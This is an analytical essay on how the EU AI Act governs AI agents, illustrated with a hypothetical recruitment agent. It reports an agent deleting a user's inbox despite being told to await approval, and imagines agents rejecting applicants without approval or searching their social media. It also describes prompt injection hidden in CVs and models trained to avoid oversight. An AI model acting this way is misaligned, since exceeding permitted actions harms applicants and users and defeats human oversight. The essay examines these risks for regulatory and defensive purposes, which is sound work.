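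A clear written exclusion can keep a general-purpose product out of the high-risk category, but once a product is in that category, written limits alone may not be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms either to restrict high-risk uses both contractually and technically, or to design for the highest tier of foreseeable misuse. For a platform outside the category, this advice goes beyond what the Act requires. It is still prudent, because an authority that applied the Commission's draft presumption about broad marketing might decide that the platform had been high-risk all along.

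### Policing what customers do

The Act gives this job mainly to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions. It must assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must do more than forward the manual to its recruiters. It may, for example, have to remove the agent's permission to send rejections in departments without a trained reviewer.

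Providers most need reports of use that breaches the instructions, but deployers' reporting duties are weakest there. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think use in accordance with the instructions may present a risk must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. This duty does not cover use that breaches the instructions. The deployer must report a serious incident in either case, and must pass on monitoring information "where relevant". But an employer that misuses the agent without a serious incident is unlikely to report itself.

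The provider's own duty to intervene depends on a fault in the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to consider its high-risk system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. A customer's misuse is not itself a fault, but it may reveal one. If support requests show that many customers skip the review step, the provider either overlooked a foreseeable misuse or chose a control that does not work. The duty applies once the provider has "reason to consider" the system non-compliant, so the provider cannot avoid it by leaving the support requests unread.

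Providers must also run a post-market monitoring system, whose purpose under Article 3(25) is to find out whether the AI system needs corrective or preventive action. Enforcing licence terms is a separate activity. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds that the Act largely does not address whether providers must also watch for customers who modify or repurpose their systems. He adds that a company selling a general-purpose system to many customers through a programming interface may be unable to monitor every use.

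Large AI companies nevertheless police some uses through their contracts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, credit and legal matters, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 set conditions for consumer-facing products used for CV screening, decisions on creditworthiness or legal advice. A qualified professional had to review the output before it became final, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI. Both companies reserved the right to detect violations and cut off access. In an MLex article by Luca Bertuzzi, republished by CEE Legal Matters, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance notes that the most advanced adopters already examine acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences.

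Neither policy banned hiring uses outright. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human review does not change a system's purpose. A policy that permits CV ranking with a human reviewer would therefore be weak evidence that recruitment lies outside the intended purpose.

### How a customer becomes the provider

A customer that takes a system beyond its intended purpose may acquire the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which this can happen to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party:

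- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It then evaluates existing staff for promotion with it, feeds it attendance data and adds a function that analyses video recordings.
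- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. Schnurr's example is a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chat system. The chat system itself does not change.

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes these rules as ensuring that accountability follows control. This fits the retailer, which decided what to add. It fits the builder of the CV-ranking tool less well, because that company controls the tool's purpose but did not train the underlying model and may be unable to examine how the model treats different groups of applicants.

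It is much harder to say when ordinary use amounts to changing the purpose. Bertuzzi imagines that Microsoft forbids customers from using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee of one customer does it anyway. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the provision a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Management might find out only when a rejected applicant requests her personal data.

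The wording offers some protection against that outcome. Article 25(1)(c) applies to those who "modify the intended purpose", and the Act defines that purpose as the use a provider specifies in its documents. An employee who types a forbidden request has not specified a purpose on the company's behalf. But Article 25 expressly includes deployers, who rarely write manuals or brochures for the tools they use. If only new documents could change a purpose, an employer could run its whole recruitment process on a general assistant and avoid the provider's duties by writing nothing down. The sensible test is whether the organisation has adopted the use, by instructing staff to do it, building it into a workflow or knowingly tolerating it.

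Schnurr's harder cases fall near that line. In one, an employer gives all staff a general assistant, and the human resources department uses it to summarise CVs but still ranks candidates by hand. Some staff also ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and experience. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, which would conflict with the Act's proportionate approach. His concern is reasonable, though the series that published his paper had support or input from companies with an interest in where the threshold is set, including Microsoft and Apple. Summaries alone seem too remote from the hiring decision, but regular comparisons that determine the shortlist are very close to the ranking that Annex III covers.

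### What the original provider must hand over

Once a customer has become the provider, the original provider keeps its duties only for the versions that other customers use. Where relevant, it must still give the new provider documentation, warnings about known weaknesses and access for testing, though Article 25(5) protects its trade secrets and intellectual property.

The documentation may not exist in a suitable form, because a company whose product was never high-risk had no duty to prepare the technical file that Article 11 requires. The company may also never have tested how its assistant ranks applicants. The new provider would then have to do most of the testing itself, with whatever access it gets.

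The original provider has none of these obligations if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense only where a customer repurposes a system that was not high-risk, because in the other two situations the system is already high-risk. The text requires a clear statement and does not mention a technical block. Schnurr wants guidance on what form the statement should take, where it should appear, and what level of technical safeguards is expected if authorities consider any necessary.

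He also points out a conflict with Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements between a high-risk provider and its suppliers. That paragraph exempts certain open-source suppliers but not suppliers that forbid high-risk use. If a customer could defy the ban and then demand help under Article 25(4), the exception would have almost no effect. A court should therefore let the ban prevail in that case, and apply Article 25(4) to suppliers that knowingly sell components for high-risk products.

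The exception protects the original provider but leaves applicants somewhat worse off. A customer that ignores the ban takes on all the provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them. It can comply only by stopping the use or finding another supplier, and neither helps the applicants it has already ranked.

The Commission has promised guidelines on these questions, including one document on responsibilities along the AI value chain and another on substantial modification. Both are on its list of planned documents, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming, and neither appears to have come out by early December.

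### When the agent itself goes beyond its task

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody misuses it. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) mentions a Meta AI security researcher who reported that an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The Act does not specify whether such an event is misuse, a malfunction or a design risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

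The definition of misuse in Article 3(13) begins with "the use of an AI system", and under the Act the deployer uses the system, not the agent itself. But the misuse may result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", so the definition does not require a person to have done anything wrong. For example, an applicant's AI assistant might write to an employer's recruitment agent about pay, and the agent might start negotiating salaries. This fits the definition because the interaction with another system led the agent to work outside its intended purpose.

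The words "result from" support a narrow reading of this wording, in which the other system must help to explain why the use fell outside the intended purpose. A mail server that correctly carries out an agent's command to delete messages does not meet that test. On a broader reading, a provider could call nearly every error an agent makes misuse, because agents do almost everything through other systems, such as mail servers, calendars and databases.

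If the employer follows the instructions and the agent still oversteps, the risk has arisen during use in accordance with the intended purpose, so it falls under Article 9(2)(a) as a risk of the design. The provider's duty to adopt measures then applies without the textual doubt that surrounds misuse, and the recital's relief from additional training does not apply. A provider should not be able to lighten its duties by calling its agent's own behaviour misuse. The employer must suspend the system and report the risk.

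The same event may also be a malfunction. The Act does not define that word, though it appears in the definition of a serious incident. It naturally covers a departure from what the provider designed the system to do. Some overreach is not a malfunction, because an agent with a vague goal and broad permissions may do exactly what its design allows. The recruitment agent could run into each of these problems:

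| What happens | Best description |
|---|---|
| Recruiters approve rejections in bulk, against the instructions | Foreseeable misuse through human behaviour |
| An applicant's AI assistant draws the agent into negotiating pay | Foreseeable misuse through interaction, if the provider could expect it |
| The agent sends rejections although its settings require approval | Design risk, and a malfunction when it occurs |
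| To fill a vacancy quickly, the agent searches applicants' social media with a tool it is allowed to use | Design risk, even if every component works as built |

In the last two cases, a sentence in the manual does little good because the deployer has not done anything the manual could forbid. An instruction to the model is not much better. Smith does not regard a comparable instruction, a prompt not to delete files, as a security control. He recommends withholding the capability itself, so that an agent that only summarises email can read messages but cannot send or delete them.

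The position is worse for a general office agent that is not high-risk. Schnurr observes that such an agent may enter a high-risk area on its own while pursuing a broader goal, and that Article 25(1)(c) fits this case poorly because it is written for cases where somebody decided to change the purpose. If a manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy by Friday and it ranks the applicants, an authority can reasonably treat the employer as having chosen a recruitment use, at least if the employer makes a practice of it. But if the manager only asks the agent to clear her inbox, and it evaluates and rejects applicants it finds there, neither she nor the provider has chosen that use. Under the present wording, there may then be no provider with high-risk duties, and the applicants would have to rely on data protection and liability law.

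## The risk management duty, step by step

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out how the provider of a high-risk AI system must decide which risks to address, how to address them, and when the system is safe enough to sell. The provider must establish, document and maintain a risk management system, a "continuous iterative process" that runs throughout the AI system's life. A finding at any stage can mean that the provider has to return to the first step.

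### From identifying risks to testing

Under Article 9(2), the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. A risk counts even if it has not yet harmed anyone. For the recruitment agent, the risks include rejecting qualified applicants, scoring one group lower than another, and emailing one candidate's details to someone else.

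The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Estimating a risk means working out how probable and severe the harm is, and evaluating it means deciding whether the provider can accept the risk or must reduce it. Misuse often makes a risk already on the list more probable. For example, if recruiters approve rejections in bulk, an error that a careful reader would have caught reaches the applicant.

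After release, the provider must also evaluate other risks that its monitoring data reveals. Suppose the logs show that the agent rejects nearly every CV submitted as a scanned image. If the provider never considered scans, this is a new risk, and the provider analyses it in the same way as the others.

Next the provider chooses "appropriate and targeted" measures. Article 9(4) requires it to consider how these interact with the Act's other requirements, since they can pull against each other. A check for ethnic bias, for example, may need data on ethnicity that the company would otherwise have good reason not to hold. Article 9(5) then puts the measures in an order of preference:

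- The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It could leave out the agent's ability to send rejections.
- Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate. It could hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application.
- It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. It could explain in the manual which kinds of CV the agent scores badly.

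Information comes last because it works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts on it. The provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have, because a warning that a statistician would understand may not help a hotel manager who hires twice a year.

Article 9(5) also gives a good textual reason to think that providers must build in some protection against misuse. Its order of preference covers the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, and these include misuse.

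Once the controls are in place, the provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, first for each hazard and then for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because small risks can add up. An applicant for one job may face small risks of a wrong score, a data leak and a misleading email. The provider could find each risk acceptable and still have a product that treats too many applicants badly.

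Paragraphs 6 to 8 of the article require the provider to test the system before sale, and during development as appropriate, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the intended purpose. A company that first measures its error rate and then declares that rate to be the threshold has not complied. The tests must show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements, and they help the provider choose its controls.

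The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already runs a risk process under another EU law may combine it with this one.

### The limit in Article 9(3)

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The recruitment company therefore has to address a bias that its agent learned from past hiring decisions, but it is not responsible for an employer's decision to hire fewer people.

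The limit in Article 9(3) is better read as separating causes the provider can influence from causes it cannot. On this reading, a danger arising from the product itself stays in the analysis even if the available controls are weak. Read literally, the limit would exclude any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce. The provider would not have to count such a risk as residual, and so would not have to judge whether the risks that are hardest to reduce are acceptable. That cannot be the purpose of a rule that also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

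On that reading, the limit excludes very few of the risks from agents. The recruitment company may be unable to retrain the language model it rents, but it chooses which model to use and which tools the agent has. It can eliminate almost any risk from an action by withholding the tool for that action.

### The draft standard and its medical ancestor

The standard meant to turn Article 9 into a working procedure, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026), is still a draft and may change without notice. Anyone can buy it, but the standards bodies give free access only to the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. Readers who haven't bought it have to infer what most of the clauses require from their headings and from the older standard on which the drafters modelled them.

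That older standard is ISO 14971, which makers of medical devices use to manage risk. The draft is almost certainly based on it. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces the opening of the draft, shows that the drafters took their definition of a risk management file from the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 and other definitions from the international guides for writing safety standards and medical-device standards. The main clauses are also in nearly the same order as in ISO 14971, from risk analysis through evaluation and control to overall residual risk, a final review, and the collection of information after sale.

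The draft changes ISO 14971's definition of harm, however. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The draft defines it as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property or the environment only if it can lead to one of these. The draft also has a separate clause on testing, which ISO 14971 lacks and Article 9 makes necessary.

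Harm stands at the end of a chain with four links. The free text defines all of them except the risk scenario, which probably corresponds to what ISO 14971 calls a sequence of events. For the recruitment agent, the chain might run as follows:

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The agent undervalues experience gained abroad |
| Risk scenario | Probably the events that expose people to the hazard | A hospital uses the agent to hire nurses, and its recruiters approve rejections in bulk |
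| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people are exposed | Foreign-trained nurses depend on a score that nobody checks |
| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with rights | A qualified nurse loses the chance of an interview because of where she trained |

The chain is useful because a provider can break it in more than one place, by correcting the scoring, stopping bulk approval, or offering rejected applicants a quick review. It also helps the provider estimate the probability of harm. Guidance in ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to split that probability into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. The draft is consistent with this split, since its note on probability mentions both exposure and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

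Some definitions are wider than a software company might expect. A user is anyone who interacts with the deployed system, and foreseeable misuse includes both intentional and unintentional behaviour by all relevant users. The recruitment company should therefore consider applicants as well as recruiters, including an applicant who hides instructions to the agent in white text on a CV. Many applicants will also fit the description of a vulnerable group, which can include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood. One note gives job loss as an example of a temporary vulnerability.

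The heading "Hierarchy of risk control" almost certainly covers the order in Article 9(5), which closely resembles the one in ISO 14971: inherently safe design, then protective measures, then safety information and training. The next clauses deal with verifying the controls, evaluating the remaining risk and checking that the provider has left no risk uncontrolled. A separate clause covers the overall residual risk. The provider apparently needs separate acceptability criteria for this, since the contents list a different process for it than for individual risks.

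The provider records all of this, including the test plan, in a risk management file, which the draft defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces. If the draft follows ISO 14971 here too, a reader must be able to trace each hazard to its analysis, its evaluation, the controls and their verification, and the judgement on the remaining risk. For the recruitment agent, this file may be the only place where an authority can see why the company thought the product was ready for sale.

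The draft's contents list omits two headings from ISO 14971. The first covers new risks that a control creates. The drafters may deal with these elsewhere, and the iterative process in Article 9 catches them anyway. The second is benefit-risk analysis. If a device fails the manufacturer's own criteria and reducing the risk further is not practicable, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer gather evidence that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. Article 9 does not allow this, which probably explains the omission. The difference makes sense because a patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a device, while a hiring tool benefits the employer and puts the applicant at risk.

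The draft's timetable is tight. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group finalised the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Comments closed in Finland on 9 July 2026, while the German standards body DIN took comments on a German and English version until 11 November. Neither CEN nor CENELEC appears to have announced a result by early December. The iTeh catalogue lists the publication date as 30 March 2027, eight months before the duties start for the recruitment agent.

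A failed vote would not necessarily end the project. ETUC reports that the companion standard on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed it as published by July. A successful vote could leave providers working with a first edition whose known faults have not been corrected. This could happen if prEN 18228 falls under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measure allows a standard that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote, and the committee then addresses the comments only in the next version.

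The draft relies for some of its requirements on a single other standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet showed those subjects divided among three separate drafts, so the committee will at least have to correct the reference.

### A standard without an acceptable level

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope of ISO 14971 contains the same sentence, except that it addresses manufacturers. Two companies selling similar recruitment agents could therefore both follow the draft, even if one accepts ten wrong rejections a year and the other accepts two hundred.

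There was good reason to leave the level open, because the same document has to serve exam grading, credit scoring, border control and hiring, and no single figure could suit them all. The EU borrowed the open criterion from medicine, where device makers have worked without a universal level for many years. However, a notified body examines the manufacturer's work for all but the lowest-risk devices, and clinical evidence and standards for particular types of device limit what a manufacturer can plausibly call acceptable. Recruitment software has no comparable body of evidence, and its provider performs the conformity assessment alone.

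The provider is not entirely free to choose, though. The draft defines acceptable risk as a level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", rather than the level a company can afford. One annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. The definitions also cover consultation with affected people and with proxies such as advocacy groups, which suggests that the drafters want providers to consult them before setting an acceptable level. The contents list places the policy for setting the criteria among management's responsibilities, so senior managers would have to answer for it as well as the engineers who run the tests.

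An authority can also question the level itself. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable, so a provider that carefully applies and documents an indefensible criterion still has an unacceptable product. The protection a harmonised standard gives in such a dispute would depend on its legal status once the Official Journal has cited it. In any case, the recruitment company should record why it chose its number, whom it consulted, and what it knows about the error rates of human recruiters and competing products.

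### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An employer's recruitment agent handles 20,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 0.5% of them, which is 100 people. The provider adds a control under which a recruiter reviews each proposed rejection before the agent sends it. In tests, the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 people a year still receive a wrong rejection:

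20,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.80) = 20

Before testing, the provider had decided that it would accept at most 10 for an employer of this size. The control removed four fifths of the harm, but the product fails the criterion, and the provider cannot yet judge the residual risk acceptable. It has to return to the choice of controls, starting again with design. These are some of its options:

| Next step | Calculation | Wrong rejections a year |
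|---|---|---|
| Redesign the scoring so that the error rate falls by half | 20,000 × 0.0025 × 0.20 | 10 |
| Add a second check that catches half of the errors the reviewers miss | 20 × 0.50 | 10 |
| Add a second check that mostly finds errors the reviewers already catch, and only 2 new ones | 20 − 2 | 18 |
| Add a warning to the manual | No measured effect | 20 |

Either of the first two options would meet the criterion. The third is a common mistake. A second check might catch half of all errors when the provider tests it alone, but if both checks rely on the same summary written by the agent, they will tend to miss errors affecting the same applicants. The provider must therefore test the controls together.

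The provider must also check whether the added control creates new risks. Reviewers who see more of each application may bring their own prejudices to it, and a slower process may cause some candidates to lose another job. If no control brings the figure down to 10, the provider can narrow the product, for example by letting the agent invite candidates but never reject them. It would then have to test whether recruiters reject everyone the agent ranks low. If narrowing the product also fails, the provider should not sell the system for this use.

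The provider should not raise the limit to 20 just because the result was 20. The draft has a process for updating criteria, and new evidence could justify a change, such as a sound study of how often human recruiters make the same mistake. But the reason must be independent of the wish to pass. Because the draft has no benefit-risk clause, the provider cannot justify a failed product by arguing that the employer saves money, or even that human recruiters would have made 60 such errors. It can use the human error rate when it first sets the criterion, if it is prepared to defend that comparison.

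The provider must also specify whether the limit applies to each employer or to the whole product, since either would be an objective criterion. If it sells the agent to ten employers of the same size, the controlled system will wrongly reject 200 people a year. A limit of 10 per employer would allow 100 wrongful rejections in total, while a limit of 10 for the whole product would allow only 10 and would become stricter with every sale. The provider must also define "wrongly". If it uses the employer's past decisions as the correct answers, the agent will score well by repeating old prejudices.

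### Why fundamental rights resist counting

Suppose the provider improves the agent until it wrongly rejects only 10 people a year, which is exactly the limit. Eight of them are among the 2,000 applicants over 55, and two are among the other 18,000. The error rate for older applicants is then 0.4%, which is 36 times the rate of about 0.011% for everyone else. The agent meets the criterion, but the total doesn't show what looks like age discrimination.

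The provider should set a second criterion for differences between groups. Some harm would still go uncounted, because a person can suffer an interference with a right without any measurable loss. The draft makes this explicit in a note to its definition of interference, which gives the example of someone looking at another person's data without consent. If the agent marks down an applicant because of her name, she has suffered unequal treatment even if she gets the interview, in which case a count of wrong rejections would not include her. An applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway may still have a complaint if the agent searched his private social media first.

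The law also does not allow a company a set number of infringements, so a provider that wrote "up to ten cases of ethnic discrimination" into its file as an acceptable level would be documenting its own breach. EU law allows direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin only under narrow exceptions, and a low annual total is not among them. Age discrimination is easier to justify, but the employer would have to show a legitimate aim and a proportionate means, and the number of people affected would not settle either point.

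The drafters seem to have seen the problem. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which may never be limited, from qualified rights, which may lawfully be limited under certain conditions. It also identifies rights that bind private companies as well as states, and notes that severity need not be a number. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists an annex on fundamental rights with headings on the scope, strength and character of a right and on the extent of an interference. These headings suggest an assessment close to a court's reasoning, but the freely available text does not show how a provider should turn that assessment into a criterion.

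The provider still needs numbers, because no control works every time and it has to know how often its own controls fail. It can use error rates to choose and compare controls, set separate limits for differences between groups, and treat every discovered case of discrimination as a defect to correct, even when the totals are within bounds. It should also set criteria for what happens afterwards, such as how quickly a person can get a human review and whether the vacancy is still open by then. This work requires legal as well as statistical skill. Nannini and colleagues observe that most engineering teams lack competence in fundamental rights, and the draft has a clause on the competence of personnel.

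### Whose risk the provider manages

Many companies already have a risk process, often based on ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's own objectives. Wrongful rejections matter in such a process because they can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. The organisation may avoid the risk, reduce it, insure against it, or knowingly accept or increase it to pursue an opportunity.

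Article 9 concerns the risk to the applicant, and insurance does not improve her chance of an interview. ISO 31000 gives guidelines on managing "risk faced by organizations", which the scope of prEN 18228 excludes in almost the same words. The draft has an annex about ISO 31000, presumably to explain the difference to companies that already use it. Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management-system standard to which companies can be certified, also covers risk to the organisation, while the Act is about people outside it. ETUC notes that the European committees planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 but did not intend it to serve as a harmonised standard under the Act.

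The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, so a company that uses it seriously will find many of the risks that Article 9 covers. But the framework lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, which it defines as the organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It does not require the company to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the people affected, or to withhold the product if it is not.

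The recruitment company can reuse much of its existing work, including its lists of risks, test results and assignment of responsibilities, but it must redo the evaluation. A risk register that ranks dangers by their cost to the company may put a data leak at the top and the mistreatment of foreign-trained nurses near the bottom, because few rejected applicants learn why they were turned down.

### Can a provider assess an open-ended agent?

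So far the recruitment agent has had one purpose and a handful of actions. In the University of Pavia policy brief *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that Article 9 breaks down for agents that are much more general. Product risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity can be estimated. Faroldi thinks general agents lack all three, and that better data or more careful testing will not supply them.

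On intended purpose, he argues that a general agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. "Helping users" is too broad to guide a risk analysis, and any description narrow enough to do so would misdescribe the product. On misuse, he compares such an agent with a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways. An agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, and it can discover new sequences itself. On probability, he points out that an agent changes the conditions under which harm occurs. For example, a recruitment agent that rewrites job advertisements after seeing who responds will change who applies next month, so the error rate its provider measured on last year's applicants may no longer hold.

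Faroldi proposes different remedies for bounded and general agents. For an agent in a closed setting, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment, he would keep quantitative risk assessment but measure the agent and its environment together. One measure is the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. Another adds up violations of fixed constraints, weighted by their probability. For the recruitment agent, the constraints might be never to reject anyone without approval and never to deceive an applicant. The first measure requires the evaluator to know the best behaviour in advance, and the second requires an estimate of how often violations occur. Faroldi considers both impossible for a truly general agent.

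For general agents he therefore proposes "normative governance", in which developers would build agents that understand legal norms and treat them as reasons for action, much as the law expects of people. He also wants the AI Office to commission a study of whether Article 9 can work for agents already on the market.

The remedy for bounded agents fits the Act well, because a limit on the probability of breaking a constraint is the kind of threshold that Article 9(8) requires. The remedy for general agents is of little use to a provider today, because the Act places its duties on companies, and a company cannot meet them by showing that its agent respects the law. This would also be hard to prove to an authority, since Faroldi holds that observers cannot reliably tell an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies with it.

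His objection is also weaker as a legal argument than as a warning about how well the duty protects people. The duty in Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, so an endless list of possible misuses does not make it impossible to perform, but does mean that performing it achieves less. A provider could conscientiously examine fifty foreseeable misuses and still know almost nothing about most of what its agent might do.

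### How far a list of actions helps

Nannini and colleagues, in mapping which EU laws apply to agents, concluded that a provider's basic task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. Although they were not answering Faroldi, the inventory can serve as a reply to him, because a provider can list what the agent is able to do even if it cannot list everything a customer might want.

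The recruitment agent reads applications, writes scores, sends emails and books interviews. It has access to the inbox, the calendar and the applicant database. It affects applicants, the referees named in their CVs, and recruiters. For each action, the provider can ask what harm it could do, to whom, and whether the agent should be able to perform it without confirmation. Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between actions that need confirmation and those that don't as a characteristic of the system that Article 9 requires the provider to assess.

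They also show how to keep the list manageable by arranging actions in four levels: domain (such as employment), process (such as hiring), type of decision (such as rejecting an applicant) and individual action. Each level inherits the risks of the one above it, so the provider can assess "rejecting an applicant" once, however the agent arrives at a rejection.

This reply is good but incomplete. It replaces an unbounded set of uses with a set of capabilities that the provider chooses. An agent with no access to a payment system, or to any tool that could reach one, cannot pay anyone, whatever steps it takes. The provider also does not need a reliable estimate of how often the model errs. When manufacturers classify software by safety under the medical-software standard IEC 62304, they assume that the software will fail. A provider can similarly assume that the agent will attempt every harmful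 action on the list, then test whether something outside the model stops it.

But as Nannini and colleagues acknowledge, a list of actions doesn't show everything an agent can bring about by combining them. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths, so ten tools and six steps allow up to a million. Nannini and colleagues consider it infeasible to examine every path before release. Grouping by type of decision helps when the harm lies in the final action, but less when it comes from the combination of actions. For example, an agent might read an internal candidate's sick leave in a calendar, lower her score and reject her, although the provider had approved each of those actions separately.

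Some entries in the inventory also cover an unlimited range of actions. "Send an email" covers every possible message, and "run code" covers almost anything a computer can do, as Faroldi says of coding agents. If an agent can find and connect to new tools while it runs, the inventory may be out of date within a day of deployment. Nannini and colleagues say that neither the draft standards nor any published guidance addresses that case. In their view, before sale a provider must have identified all these problems, described how it mitigates them, and set up monitoring that detects when the mitigation is not enough, but it need not have solved them all.

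That account describes the process fairly but is too favourable about the result, because Article 9(5) still requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, and a long list of admitted gaps does not support that judgement. The inventory works for agents with a few fixed tools, which are roughly the agents that Faroldi also considers measurable. If an agent can run arbitrary code or pick up new tools, a provider that wants to offer it for hiring has to remove those abilities for that use, or restrict them so tightly that the inventory is complete again.

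## Limits, logs and human oversight for systems that act on their own

After listing the actions a recruitment agent can take, its provider must decide which ones the agent may take alone, what record each action leaves, and when a person must step in. Articles 15, 12 and 14 of the AI Act govern these choices. They state the result the provider must achieve and leave most of the design to the provider.

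### Limits outside the model

A high-risk system must keep its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at an appropriate level throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. It must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance.

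Resisting third parties is especially hard for an agent that reads strangers' documents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. An applicant can exploit this by hiding a command to the agent in a CV, an attack known as prompt injection.

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that Article 15 names familiar attacks, such as poisoned training data, but not prompt injection. The omission probably makes little legal difference, because the general duty covers any attack that exploits a vulnerability to alter the system's output, including a command that an applicant plants in a CV.

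The provider could instruct the model never to send a rejection without a recruiter's approval, or it could have the surrounding software block any rejection that lacks a recorded approval. The software limit is much stronger evidence of compliance because an assessor can read the rule, check that every route to the mail server passes through it, and test it with a few cases. The rule also works the same way whatever a CV contains.

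If the provider sets a limit by instructing the model, it can check whether the limit holds only by sampling the model's behaviour. If *n* independent tests show no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that upper limit is about 0.3%, or 60 unapproved rejections in 20,000. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an applicant who wants to trick the agent will look for a case the provider did not test.

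Nannini and colleagues describe how to build such limits. The agent should have no more access than the user who gave it the task. It should receive credentials only for the action it is about to perform, and the software should reduce its permissions when it handles untrusted content. For example, after opening a CV, the recruitment agent might be able to write only to that applicant. Training can also make a model tend to avoid oversight, which is another reason to put limits where the model cannot change them.

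Permissions control which tools an agent can use, but do little to ensure that it uses them well. For example, an agent with permission to write scores can write unfair ones. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others, which found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, which some tasks lack. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. Their point applies only partly to recruitment. The provider can measure how often the agent misreads a qualification or overlooks a required licence, but it has no correct list of "the five best candidates" to check against. The provider should declare the narrow metrics it can defend and explain in the instructions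 what they leave out.

### Records of what the agent did

Article 12, as reproduced on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other high-risk systems must choose which events to log so that the system is traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose".

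For each action of the recruitment agent, a useful log would record:

- what started the action, and whether a person or the agent initiated it
- which documents the agent had read
- which tool it used, and with what settings
- which versions of the model, instructions and permissions were in force
- who approved the action, if anyone
- what happened as a result

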